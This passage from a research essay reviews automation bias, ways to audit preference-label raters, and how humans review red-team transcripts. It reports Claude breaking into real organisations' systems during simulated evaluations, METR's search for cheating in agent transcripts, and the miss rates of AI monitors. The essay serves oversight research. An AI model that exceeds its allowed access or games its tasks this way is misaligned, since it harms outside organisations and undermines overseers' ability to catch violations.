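Han and colleagues also logged whether people took a step to check the advice, such as zooming in on the image or opening the card. Their percentages for the cases with wrong advice give these counts:

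| | Rejected the wrong advice | Followed it | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a logged step to check | 71 | 40 | 64% |
| Took no such step | 110 | 115 | 49% |

People reached better verdicts when they checked the advice, though those who already doubted it may have been more likely to check. Even after checking, people followed wrong advice more than a third of the time. Everyone also received wrong advice on the same six cases, so those cases may have been harder to read than the other 18. The researchers adjusted for a rough estimate of difficulty, but harder images could still explain why people looked longer and did worse on those cases.

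### Systems that are almost always right

People in the X-ray task had to judge every case, but someone supervising a nearly perfect system may have nothing to correct for half an hour. Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes, one missed target and one false alarm. The false alarm gave participants something to check, and 67% correctly identified it, but only 34% identified the miss, which came with no signal.

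People who detected the failures looked longer at the centre feed and moved their eyes to it more often. Those who caught the false alarm also had a more complex pattern of eye movements in the two minutes around it. But half of that window came after the failure, so the pattern may be partly a result of detecting it, since anyone who noticed had a reason to look around. Trust in the system rose among people who did not detect the failures, which could make them less watchful for the next one.

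In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants used an AI-based dashboard to select job applicants. Those who checked its recommendations more intensively selected more suitable people. This is a correlation, and conscientious people may both check more and choose better for other reasons.

The researchers also varied the instructions. Participants checked more when warned that the system could make errors, but not when told that they were responsible for the decision. Warned participants also rated their own decisions more highly, though that doesn't show they chose better applicants.

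Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. They concluded that putting more effort into verifying an AI's recommendations makes people less likely to follow wrong ones, and that explanations are often not enough to improve accuracy.

### Reviewing AI-written code

Reviewing AI-written code is much like red-team review, since both involve reading technical material in which a single line may matter. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software professionals as they reviewed four short Python files, all written by human programmers. Some passages were labelled as AI-generated, and other participants saw the same passages without the label.

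People spent longer on labelled code, especially when a passage was complex. For one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds of fixation time, an increase of 60%. But the distance their eyes jumped between fixations did not change. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of close, line-by-line reading, so they conclude that reviewers spent more time on labelled code without being more thorough. Many of the reviewers had said they examined it more thoroughly.

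Jump length is a limited measure of thoroughness because it doesn't change when someone reads the same lines twice. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used the prompt in their review. Participants may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, which is a form of checking.

The experiment can't show whether the extra time helped, because Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but chose not to measure whether anyone found them. They also spread the faults across labelled and unlabelled passages, so the result applies to code that people believe an AI wrote, whether or not the code is wrong.

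Two earlier eye-tracking studies that they cite address errors more directly. Park and colleagues found that the logical correctness of code had no effect on total review time. Chandrika and colleagues found that longer fixation on the buggy code was associated with finding more bugs. Both can be true, because a reviewer may spend longer on a faulty line and less time elsewhere.

Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, asked 37 students to review code patches labeled as high or low priority. The label affected how long the students took and where they looked, but not whether they accepted the patch. The study did not present the patches as AI-written.

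In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in AI-generated code and logged what 917 students in an introductory programming course did over 2,636 sessions. Students wrote prompts, which an AI model turned into programs. If a program was correct, the platform usually replaced it with a version that contained a small bug.

Students were more likely to edit the code directly after a planted bug than after an error that came from their own prompt, and their next attempt succeeded more often. But a program with one small fault is easier to repair than one based on a misunderstood task, so this doesn't mean that they examined the planted bugs more closely. The platform also ran tests and told students when the code failed, so the logs show how people repair code once they know it is wrong. A reviewer without such an alert first has to notice the bug,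 and neither this study nor the one by Khojah and colleagues measured how often people do.

### A failing heart-sound classifier

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) report a trial that measured participants' verdicts, confidence and trust, but not their attention. The 48 participants, all physicians or final-year medical students, classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI, after reading that it had been 96% accurate in testing. The AI was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten cases, the graphs on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound.

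Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. The researchers expected this to help, because people who have already formed a view should be less likely to adopt the AI's. But in the last block, these participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 27 percentage points. There is therefore no evidence that answering first helped in that block, and only weak evidence that it lowered accuracy.

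The accuracy of participants' first answers did not change significantly over the four blocks, so neither harder recordings nor tiredness can easily explain the decline. Participants lost accuracy after they saw the AI's answer. In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so everyone who switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one.

The verdicts don't show why people switched. Participants could replay each recording, so some may have listened again and convinced themselves that they had misheard, while others changed their answers without replaying it. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that participants doubted themselves more than they doubted the AI, because confidence in their first answers fell even though the accuracy of those answers did not. A record of replays would at least distinguish the people who listened again from those who simply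 deferred.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that leaves a similar gap. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experienced radiologists may have looked at the images more carefully, or looked in the same way but trusted what they saw more.

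### When more attention helps

None of these studies controlled how long people looked at the evidence, and they differ in many other ways, so any account of when attention helps is partly conjecture. It probably depends partly on how plainly the advice conflicts with what the person already believes. The intensive-care physicians and half of the heart-sound participants gave their own answers before seeing the AI's. A physician would find it hard to reconcile an extreme dose with her own prescription, but a participant could easily doubt that he had heard a faint murmur. Looking again may do little for someone who has the right answer but trusts the AI more than herself.

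Where people look also matters. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* describes a study in which accuracy improved when people looked longer at the abnormal parts of a heart tracing. In another, fewer fixations and shorter reading times were associated with higher accuracy. These findings are consistent if skilled readers go straight to the abnormality and spend little time on the rest. For the same reason, a reviewer's total time on a transcript could fall as her scrutiny improves. The physicians who looked longer at an unsafe recommendation were looking at the AI's claim, but the evidence for or against it was on the chart and the monitor.

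People can look at an error for a long time and still miss it if, like Carla, they don't know enough to recognise it. Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, reviewed 23 studies with 778 participants and found no gaze pattern that held across different kinds of material. Where the studies supported an interpretation, longer viewing was more often associated with difficulty, uncertainty or checking than with liking. Viewers had trouble identifying realistic fake media even when they inspected it closely.

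## How could preference labelling be audited with these measures?

Companies and researchers who collect preference labels already test recruits before the work starts, hide easy items in the work, set minimum times and compare raters' answers with each other. These checks catch people who click at random, but a rater who reads only the first three sentences of each answer and then makes a sensible choice would pass most of them.

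### Current checks on raters

Many projects begin with a qualification test. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutors, online recruits had to judge at least 8 of 10 items correctly, and 24 of 33 passed. If each item has two possible answers, someone who guesses would pass about 5% of the time, and someone who is right 70% of the time would pass 38% of the time. A ten-item test can therefore exclude most guessers, but it can't measure how good the other recruits are. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) used a higher threshold, requiring its question writers to score 95% on practice jobs with known answers. The researchers then audited 10% of the finished jobs.

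Attention checks keep testing raters as they work. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries compared answers from AI models. During training, 9.4% of their tasks were attention tests in which only one of four answers was relevant to the request. If the user wanted a school science essay, for example, the other answers might be a recipe, a joke and something about booking a cruise. The project removed anyone who failed two of these tests. In all, it removed more than 350 people for failing several quality checks. Anna would pass, because she could recognise the test from the first few words of each answer. *Play Favorites* (2025) used harder items, written to deserve a low rating on one particular quality.

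Minimum times tend to be low. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) required only five seconds per task. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which collected preferences about how AI agents handle private information, removed clearly rushed cases and also checked raters' written reasons. An AI model scored how specific each reason was, and people reviewed the raters whose reasons it flagged most often. According to Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, OpenAI's contractors must read a real user's prompt and summarise what the user wants before they rate and criticise the answers. The summary is good evidence that they understood the prompt, but it doesn't show that they read the answers.

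Agreement checks can discard the work of careful raters. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected three to five labels for each pair, kept the three that agreed most and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. Agreement among the remaining labels was 0.89, where 1 is perfect, but the filtering guaranteed a high figure. If four raters stop early and prefer the flawed rice answer while a fifth reads to the end and strongly prefers the other answer, this procedure discards the fifth rater's label as an outlier. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* went further, repeatedly dropping all the work of the crowdworker with the lowest estimated competence until agreement reached a set level.

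Checking labels against known answers would be a better test, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that preferences often have no true label. A developer can't reliably detect careless labels from the trained model's performance either. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in a dataset at random, a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 30% of the labels did far more damage when they came from the closest pairs than from the clearest ones.

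### A fuller audit

The audit described below is a proposal based on the evidence on reading and missed errors, not an established method. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, some in very different kinds of work, but nobody seems to have used them together on preference labels.

| Step | Closest trial so far |
|---|---|
| Mark the passages needed to judge an item | Manzey and colleagues, with gauges instead of text |
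| Plant errors early and late in answers | Attention checks are routine, but usually obvious and not varied by position |
| Log scrolling and visible text for everyone | Chang and colleagues logged cursor positions and the share of text viewed |
| Record reading closely in a subsample | de Langis and colleagues, with blurred text |
| Ask about a passage after the verdict | Manzey and colleagues asked students about gauges |
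| Sort missed errors by cause | Manzey and colleagues, with 11 students |

To see how the steps fit together, take the rice answer with the false fourth sentence and give it this rival:

> Leftover rice should go in the fridge within an hour of cooking and be eaten the next day, heated until it is steaming. Any rice that has stood on the counter overnight should be thrown away.

### Marking passages and planting errors

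Before anyone labels the pair, a food-safety specialist marks the passages a rater would need to judge it. In this example, they are the fourth sentence of the first answer and the last sentence of the second. These sentences contradict each other, so a rater who reads both has a reason to look up the claim even if she knows nothing about rice. The developer can then calculate a necessary-information score for each rater instead of relying on the share of words she covered.

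A second specialist should mark the pair independently, because people can disagree about which passages matter. The audit will have to exclude pairs with no decisive passage, as may be the case with two poems, and pairs in which an answer is bad because of something it leaves out. Its results will therefore describe only items whose quality depends on a few identifiable sentences.

The developer next writes three versions of the first answer. One is correct throughout and tells people to throw the rice away. The false claim is the fourth sentence of the second version and the opening sentence of the third. Each rater sees one version, chosen at random. Suppose the answer wins 65% of its comparisons when it is correct, 60% when the error comes late and 45% when it comes early. The late error would have lowered its win rate by 5 percentage points and the early one by 20, which would suggest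 that many raters did not take in the last part of the answer.

An opening sentence is also more prominent than a later one, so part of the difference could reflect emphasis. The developer can check this by moving the correct sentence to the beginning as well. A single pair would need about 90 verdicts on each version for a 15-point difference to equal two standard errors, so it makes more sense to plant errors in many pairs and pool the results.

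Planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automatic checks on a system that turns questions into database searches. The checks stopped every planted error of four kinds and 70% to 90% of those of four other kinds, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the system itself produced. A similar gap could arise with human raters, because whoever plants the errors can only plant the kinds they think of. A developer could reduce the problem by reusing real mistakes that specialists have found in earlier answers.

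The developer should also keep the planted versions out of the training data and tell raters afterwards which claims were false. Otherwise, some raters may believe, for example, that reheating makes old rice safe.

### Recording how raters read

A rater's browser can log what was on the screen, for how long, and whether she opened a source. For the rice pair, these logs show little except the total time, because both answers fit on one screen. At 1,000 words a minute, the limit for reading with understanding, the 91 words in the two answers take 5.5 seconds to read, so a three-second verdict shows that the rater didn't read both. A verdict after 20 seconds could come from any of the four raters. With longer answers, the log can also show that the last paragraph never appeared on the screen.

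A smaller group agrees to closer recording, either with blurred text at home or with an eye tracker in a laboratory. Webcams aren't accurate enough to show whether someone read a particular sentence. De Langis and colleagues recommend paying people more to work with blurred text, because it slows them down.

This group mainly helps the developer interpret the ordinary logs. If raters whose screens showed the last paragraph for under two seconds almost never uncovered its words in the blurred version, the developer can give more weight to similarly short display times in everyone else's logs as a sign that the paragraph went unread. Volunteers may be more careful than people who decline, so the developer should compare how often the two groups catch planted errors before applying the volunteers' results to the others.

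### Asking about a passage after the verdict

After about one in twenty verdicts, chosen at random, the page hides both answers and shows the rater two questions about the first one. For example, the first question might be what the answer said about rice left out overnight, with the options that reheating makes it safe, that people should throw it away, that they should chill it again, or that the answer didn't mention it. The second question would then be whether that advice is right.

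De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of answers to encourage people to finish reading. These questions measure reading less well if raters can predict them, so they should also cover opening sentences and answers without planted errors, and be rare enough that most labels come from people reading in their usual way. A rater who hasn't read the passage will still guess the first answer correctly a quarter of the time.

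The second question may also make people doubt a claim they had accepted a minute earlier. Carla might start to wonder about the bacteria only because someone asked, and her reply would then make her look better informed than she was when she chose.

Short questions can't uncover every cause. Ghafouri and colleagues propose that developers of important datasets interview 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria and reach their judgments. Interviews depend on the annotators' memory and self-knowledge, but could reveal a confusing instruction or a page that hides the end of an answer behind a second scrollbar.

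### Matching the remedy to the cause

Manzey and colleagues distinguished three causes of a missed error. Text requires a fourth, which is that a person like Carla can understand a claim but not know that it is false.

| Cause | Evidence | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reached the passage | No gaze or cursor near it, and a wrong answer about what it said | Anna | Shorter items or more time |
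| Reached it but didn't take it in | Gaze or cursor on it, and a wrong answer about what it said | Ben | Practice with errors, highlighted differences |
| Took it in but believed it | Right about what it said, wrong about whether it is true | Carla | Time and tools for checking, or a specialist |
| Knew it was false but chose the answer anyway | Both answers right | David | Clearer instructions on how much errors should count |

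A rater in the last row may have had a good reason, so the developer should ask for it before treating the label as a mistake. The developer can also compare how often raters choose the correct and false versions to see whether the error affects their choices as a group, which can't be determined from any individual record.

The evidence is stronger for some remedies than for others. In the gauge experiment, seeing an automated aid fail made students less likely to follow it the next time, so it is reasonable to try giving raters like Ben practice with planted errors and quick feedback. *PlaylistEval* (2026) underlined the differences between two answers to help its raters spot small changes, and let them switch the underlining off. This works for answers that are nearly identical, but in the rice pair almost every word would be underlined.

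More time may help Carla as well as Anna. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (Casilli, 2025) quotes a newspaper report about a worker who rated Google's AI. The worker's time limit for reading, fact-checking and rating responses of about 500 words each fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. At 238 words a minute, a response of that length takes about two minutes to read, so the shorter limit left enough time for reading and mostly cut the time for checking. A gaze record could therefore look perfect while the labels got worse. Wang and colleagues encouraged their raters to check facts on the internet, which addresses Carla's problem directly if the raters have time to do it.

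### How many flagged labels are really careless?

A developer could combine short response times, unopened passages and other signs of low scrutiny into one flag. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 labels were given without enough scrutiny, and that the flag catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the other 900. It will then flag 80 labels correctly and 90 wrongly, and miss 20. More than half of the flagged labels will therefore come from raters who examined the outputs properly.

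The same flag is worth much more or much less at other base rates:

| Labels lacking scrutiny, per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 560 | 448 | 44 | 91% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to ordinary preference labelling. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked crowdworkers whether "they" referred to one person or several, and had to disregard 23 of the 41 workers, or 56%. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. The 56% is a share of workers rather than labels, though, and it comes from one small group. A developer would have to estimate the rate for its own raters, using the planted errors and the questions after verdicts.

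In the second row, a developer who sends all 170 flagged pairs to a careful second rater pays for 17% more labels and gets 80 of the 100 unexamined pairs read properly. The other 90 flagged pairs had already been examined properly, so relabelling them costs money but harms nobody. If the developer instead withholds pay for flagged labels, raters lose pay for those 90. The developer should also send some randomly chosen unflagged pairs to the second rater to find out how many bad labels the flag misses.

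Collecting more flags on the same person doesn't fully solve this. Someone who reads unusually fast, or a specialist who goes straight to the decisive sentence, may set off the same false alarm repeatedly, so ten flags on their work could all come from the same mistake.

### How many planted errors are enough?

A rater's catch rate, the share of planted errors she notices, seems fairer because it measures what she found rather than her behaviour, but estimating it precisely takes many planted errors. If she catches 35 of 50, her rate is 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50), or 6.5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 13 points, so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%.

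If one item in twenty contains a planted error, a rater has to label 1,000 items to encounter 50 errors. A margin of error of 5 points would require about 320 errors, or 6,400 items. The raters in the blurred-text study each judged ten pairs.

If a developer dismissed every rater who caught fewer than 60% of 50 planted errors, about one in twenty raters whose true rate is 70% would lose their jobs through bad luck. Two raters who scored 70% and 60% might be equally good, since the margin of error on the difference between them is almost 19 percentage points.

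The same numbers are much more useful for a whole project. If 100 raters each see ten planted errors, the developer can estimate the overall catch rate from 1,000 observations. The margin of error is then about 3 percentage points, or somewhat more because verdicts from the same rater or on the same item tend to be similar. That is precise enough to show whether raters miss more errors at the end of an answer, late in a shift or under a shorter time limit.

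Developers should therefore use these records to choose which labels to recheck and which parts of the task to redesign. They shouldn't use them to dismiss individuals, except in extreme cases. For example, someone who submits hundreds of verdicts on 356-word items in three seconds each can't have read them, and no plausible measurement error would explain that record.

### Faked reading and deliberate sabotage

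Raters who know that the page records their cursor can move it down the text without reading. In blurred text, a rater who does this won't slow down at unexpected words, but detecting the difference takes a lot of text. Answers to the questions after verdicts are harder to fake, because the rater needs to know what the passage said.

Some raters may read carefully and still give bad labels on purpose. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies said they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. Picking the worst answer may require close reading, so this person's gaze, response times and comprehension answers could all suggest careful work. To detect the sabotage, an audit would need to include pairs in which one answer is already known to be better.

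### Raters who use chatbots

A rater can also give the whole task to a chatbot, including the questions about the text if she saved a copy of it. The label then records the chatbot's preference, which the developer could have obtained more cheaply. Estimates of how often this happens vary greatly, partly because researchers count different things.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) made the largest direct count, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific, a platform for paid research tasks, with records of 712,930 submissions. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs of chatbot use among 250 people who took a survey about drones in mid-2025. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a study of surveys that AI seemed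 to have completed.

| Source | What the figure counts | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% | Not studied |
| Xu and Malkin | People who seemed to use AI for at least one written answer | Under 10% | Over 80% |
| Retraction Watch | Survey data that chatbots seemed to have completed | Little evidence on nearly all platforms in wide use | 16% |

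The 1% figure could be too low, because Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT use and most of the workers also used other AI services. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. Xu and Malkin could not tell for certain which answers came from a chatbot. Still, the gap between the two platforms in their study is so large that where a developer recruits raters probably matters more than any detection method.

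About 53% of the chatbot-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for written text doesn't examine. Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions. Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64% of these submissions, so a developer should find more chatbot use by looking for patterns across each rater's whole history than by examining labels one at a time.

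Speed is a common but unreliable sign that a crowdworker used a chatbot. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 44 who had seen chatbot use among their crowdworkers, 28 named unusually fast work as a signal. Sehgal and colleagues, however, found more assistance in submissions that took longer. Both findings can be true, because long tasks give workers more opportunities and stronger reasons to seek help, and someone using a chatbot may still finish a long task early.

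Copying and pasting is better evidence. Xu and Malkin found it fairly reliable, but data quality fell when they disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk. Logging pastes without blocking them therefore seems better, though it won't catch someone who photographs the screen with a phone. According to Cox, the instructions for OpenAI's contractors say that AI detectors are unreliable and that reviewers should judge the overall pattern of someone's work.

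A rater who is confirmed to have visited a chatbot may still have examined the answer. Carla, for example, might have checked it by asking a chatbot whether reheating makes old rice safe. A developer that bans chatbots, as Wang and colleagues did, should give raters another quick way to look things up.

### The effects of monitoring on workers

Some raters already work under surveillance. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report, describes a former journalist who uses the name Katya. She had to agree to install monitoring software before starting a project for Mercor, a company that sells training data. She was short of money and signed at once.

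In the study by Yang, Hu and colleagues, most people who worked with an eye tracker reported some negative effect, usually small or temporary. A developer should therefore justify gaze tracking by what it expects to learn, and should test any claim that the tracking itself improves the labels, for example by making raters more careful.

The possible strain on raters is another reason to record gaze only in a small group and for a limited time. Scroll logs are less intrusive, but raters should know about those too, and what the developer will use them for.

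### Consent and the law

Gaze recordings linked to a worker are personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. European regulators doubt that workers can freely consent to monitoring by an employer, because refusing may have consequences for them. Katya's case shows why the same doubt applies to contractors. A voluntary gaze study therefore needs an equally well-paid alternative for those who decline, and a promise that the recordings won't affect anyone's access to work. Consent may still not be a sufficient legal basis, so a developer would need legal advice for each country where its raters live.

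Developers can also collect less data about raters. Software on the rater's own computer could turn the camera video into a short record, such as "looked at the left answer for 12 seconds", and delete the video immediately. In a laboratory study, researchers could keep the time spent on each marked passage and discard the rest once they have checked the recording's quality.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as faces, voices or eye movements, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover eye tracking in itself. The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines say, for example, that software may track students' eyes during an online exam to see where they are looking, as long as it doesn't infer emotions. But they treat using emotion recognition to measure students' interest and attention as prohibited.

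By analogy, the ban probably covers a system that scores a rater as bored or frustrated, but not a record that her gaze reached the fourth sentence. It is less clear whether it covers a score for "attentiveness". Even if the ban doesn't apply, the Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, and data protection law still covers the recordings.

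## How could the review of red-team transcripts be audited?

The audit steps for preference labels also apply to the review of red-team transcripts, but a developer has to adapt them to long documents in which violations are rare. A rater who compares the two rice answers reads 91 words and always has to pick a winner, while a reviewer of red-team transcripts may have to search the record of many hours of an AI model's work and will usually be right to find nothing.

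A modern transcript includes the output of the commands the model ran. The UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts from its own safety tests and found that many would fill dozens of pages. At 238 words a minute, a forty-page transcript with 400 words per page would take 67 minutes to read.

### How people review transcripts

Early red-team transcripts were much shorter. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers try to make Anthropic's models behave badly, mostly in conversations of one to four turns. Reviewers then judged 1,000 of these attacks, with three people reading each one.

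The researchers ran into two problems that remain today. Some red-teamers asked for instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine, and the researchers didn't know whether the people judging the replies understood enough chemistry to say how dangerous they were. The material could also be distressing, so reviewers could preview the harmful text and skip the conversation. An audit should record skipped conversations separately from verdicts of "no violation". A reviewer may also look only briefly at a disturbing passage to protect herself, rather than out of carelessness.

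Today an AI model often reads the transcripts first. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a model that reads the records of OpenAI's coding agents after each session and sends suspicious cases to people. In other work people read everything, but only in small batches. For example, Anthropic used an automated tool to run its models through simulated deployments, and researchers reviewed the transcripts by hand.

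A first review can miss incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found six in which Claude, after being told it was in a simulation without internet access, had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later reported that the search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts containing another such incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. People would have needed about 1.5 million hours to read those at ten minutes each.

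METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, collected 10,919 transcripts of models working on software and research tasks. It used keyword searches, unusual scores and some automated classification to look for cheating and similar behaviour, and people reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts. METR presumed the other 8,229 harmless but estimated that 6% of those labels were wrong. That would be about 490 transcripts, more than twice the number of unprompted examples of such behaviour it had found.

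### Who sees the grader's verdict first?

Reviewers who see an automated grader's verdict before reading a transcript may adopt it without checking it, which is called automation bias. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) displayed the grader's criticisms beside each transcript and asked experienced data scientists whether each criticism was correct. Reviewing a transcript took about 20 minutes for customer-service tasks and 30 for coding tasks. The reviewers saw only transcripts in which a grader had flagged at least one error. Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge that this design favours checking whether the flags are right over finding errors the graders missed.

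Other teams hide the grader's verdict from reviewers. The reviewers for *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI agents notice risks, never saw the grader's labels. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), four researchers labelled 100 red-team responses without knowing how many attacks the automated graders had counted as successful. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on a transcript, gave their own labels, and only then recorded whether they agreed with the grader.

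Hiding the grader's verdict makes the reviewer's judgment independent, but not necessarily careful. A reviewer who answers first may also change her answer once she sees the grader's. In the heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues, answering before seeing the AI's advice had no clear benefit.

### How often reviewers agree

Ganguli and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa to measure how closely reviewers and the original attacker agreed on an attack's success. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was only 0.32 for ratings on a five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's ratings.

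Recent agreement figures are often higher, especially when the question is narrow. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people applied safety criteria written for each case and gave the same verdict on 210 of 216 transcripts (97%). In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of reviewers judged whether an agent had stayed within its authority and safety limits throughout an exchange, and agreed on 128 of 160 exchanges (80%). In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three people labelled single actions and reached a kappa of 0.84. But another person had already removed steps that seemed uninformative, so the three could not catch mistakes made in removing them.

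How often reviewers agree can depend more on the question than on the material. Reviewers for *AgentBoundary* (2026) gave exactly the same score 91.5% of the time for the risk of an agent's tool calls, but only 49.6% of the time for the agent's helpfulness. Three graduate students who labelled 50 unsafe transcripts for *ATBench* (2026) matched the benchmark's final labels about 85% of the time on where the risk came from, but only 60% to 72% of the time on how the agent had failed. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two evaluators agreed in all 720 English cases on whether the model had refused, but disagreed in 32 of them about harm.

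An audit should drop transcripts that have no clear right label, because a reviewer who misses a violation that experts dispute may still have read the transcript closely. *AURA-Eval* similarly dropped eight samples because the scenario was unclear or more than one label was defensible.

High agreement is even weaker evidence of scrutiny for red-team transcripts than for preference labels. Suppose 20 of 2,000 transcripts contain a violation. A reviewer who passes everything without reading is right 99% of the time, and two such reviewers agree on every transcript. Now suppose two careful reviewers each miss six of the 20 violations, independently of each other, and raise no false alarms. They would disagree on only about eight transcripts (20 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 8.4). That is 99.6% agreement, with a kappa of about 0.70, which many researchers would call substantial.

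### People miss rare targets more often

The 30% in that example comes from an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), who asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect.

Later experiments found the same. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people may miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most a tenth of the pictures. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of trials from a smartphone game in which players search luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's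 *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The incidents at Anthropic were far rarer, at six in 141,006 runs.

When targets are rare, people seem to miss more of them partly because they stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes the misses to lapses of attention. Some misses are slips, in which people press the wrong button too quickly and correct themselves if they get the chance, so letting reviewers withdraw their last verdict would be an easy precaution.

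All of these experiments used pictures, so we can only infer that rarity has the same effect on people reading transcripts. Reviewers of transcripts also have to decide what counts as a violation, and rarity can lead them to flag more. David Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge research proposals, and as clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people began to reject milder ones. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Patrick Cox, 2026) examines the role of feedback in these two effects. Because rarity could cause both kinds of error, a developer should measure false alarms as well as misses.

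If an AI monitor reads the transcripts first, violations make up a larger share of what reviewers read. METR found that the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of bad transcripts while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless ones. A monitor that caught 85% would pass on 17 of the 20 violations, along with 99 false alarms. Reviewers would then read 116 transcripts instead of 2,000 (about 6%), and about 15% of the 116 would contain a violation. If reviewers missed a fifth of the 17, then together with the three the monitor missed, about six violations would go undetected, the same as before.

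But three of those six would never have reached a person, so no record of the reviewers' behaviour could reveal them. The monitor might also do worse in practice, because many of METR's test cases came from models told to misbehave, and METR says those cases were often obvious. An audit should therefore plant violations before the automated reading, to test the whole process.

### Fictional weapons at airports

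Airports have planted targets in screeners' ordinary work for years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. The system also records every fictional item she misses.

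In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these events, collected from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a fictional item to 2.9% of bags. The researchers wanted to know how many events it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured this with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck.

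In most half-year periods, about 100 events per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the scores have consequences for individuals, and that took between 159 and 324 events. A standard formula described the growth in reliability well:

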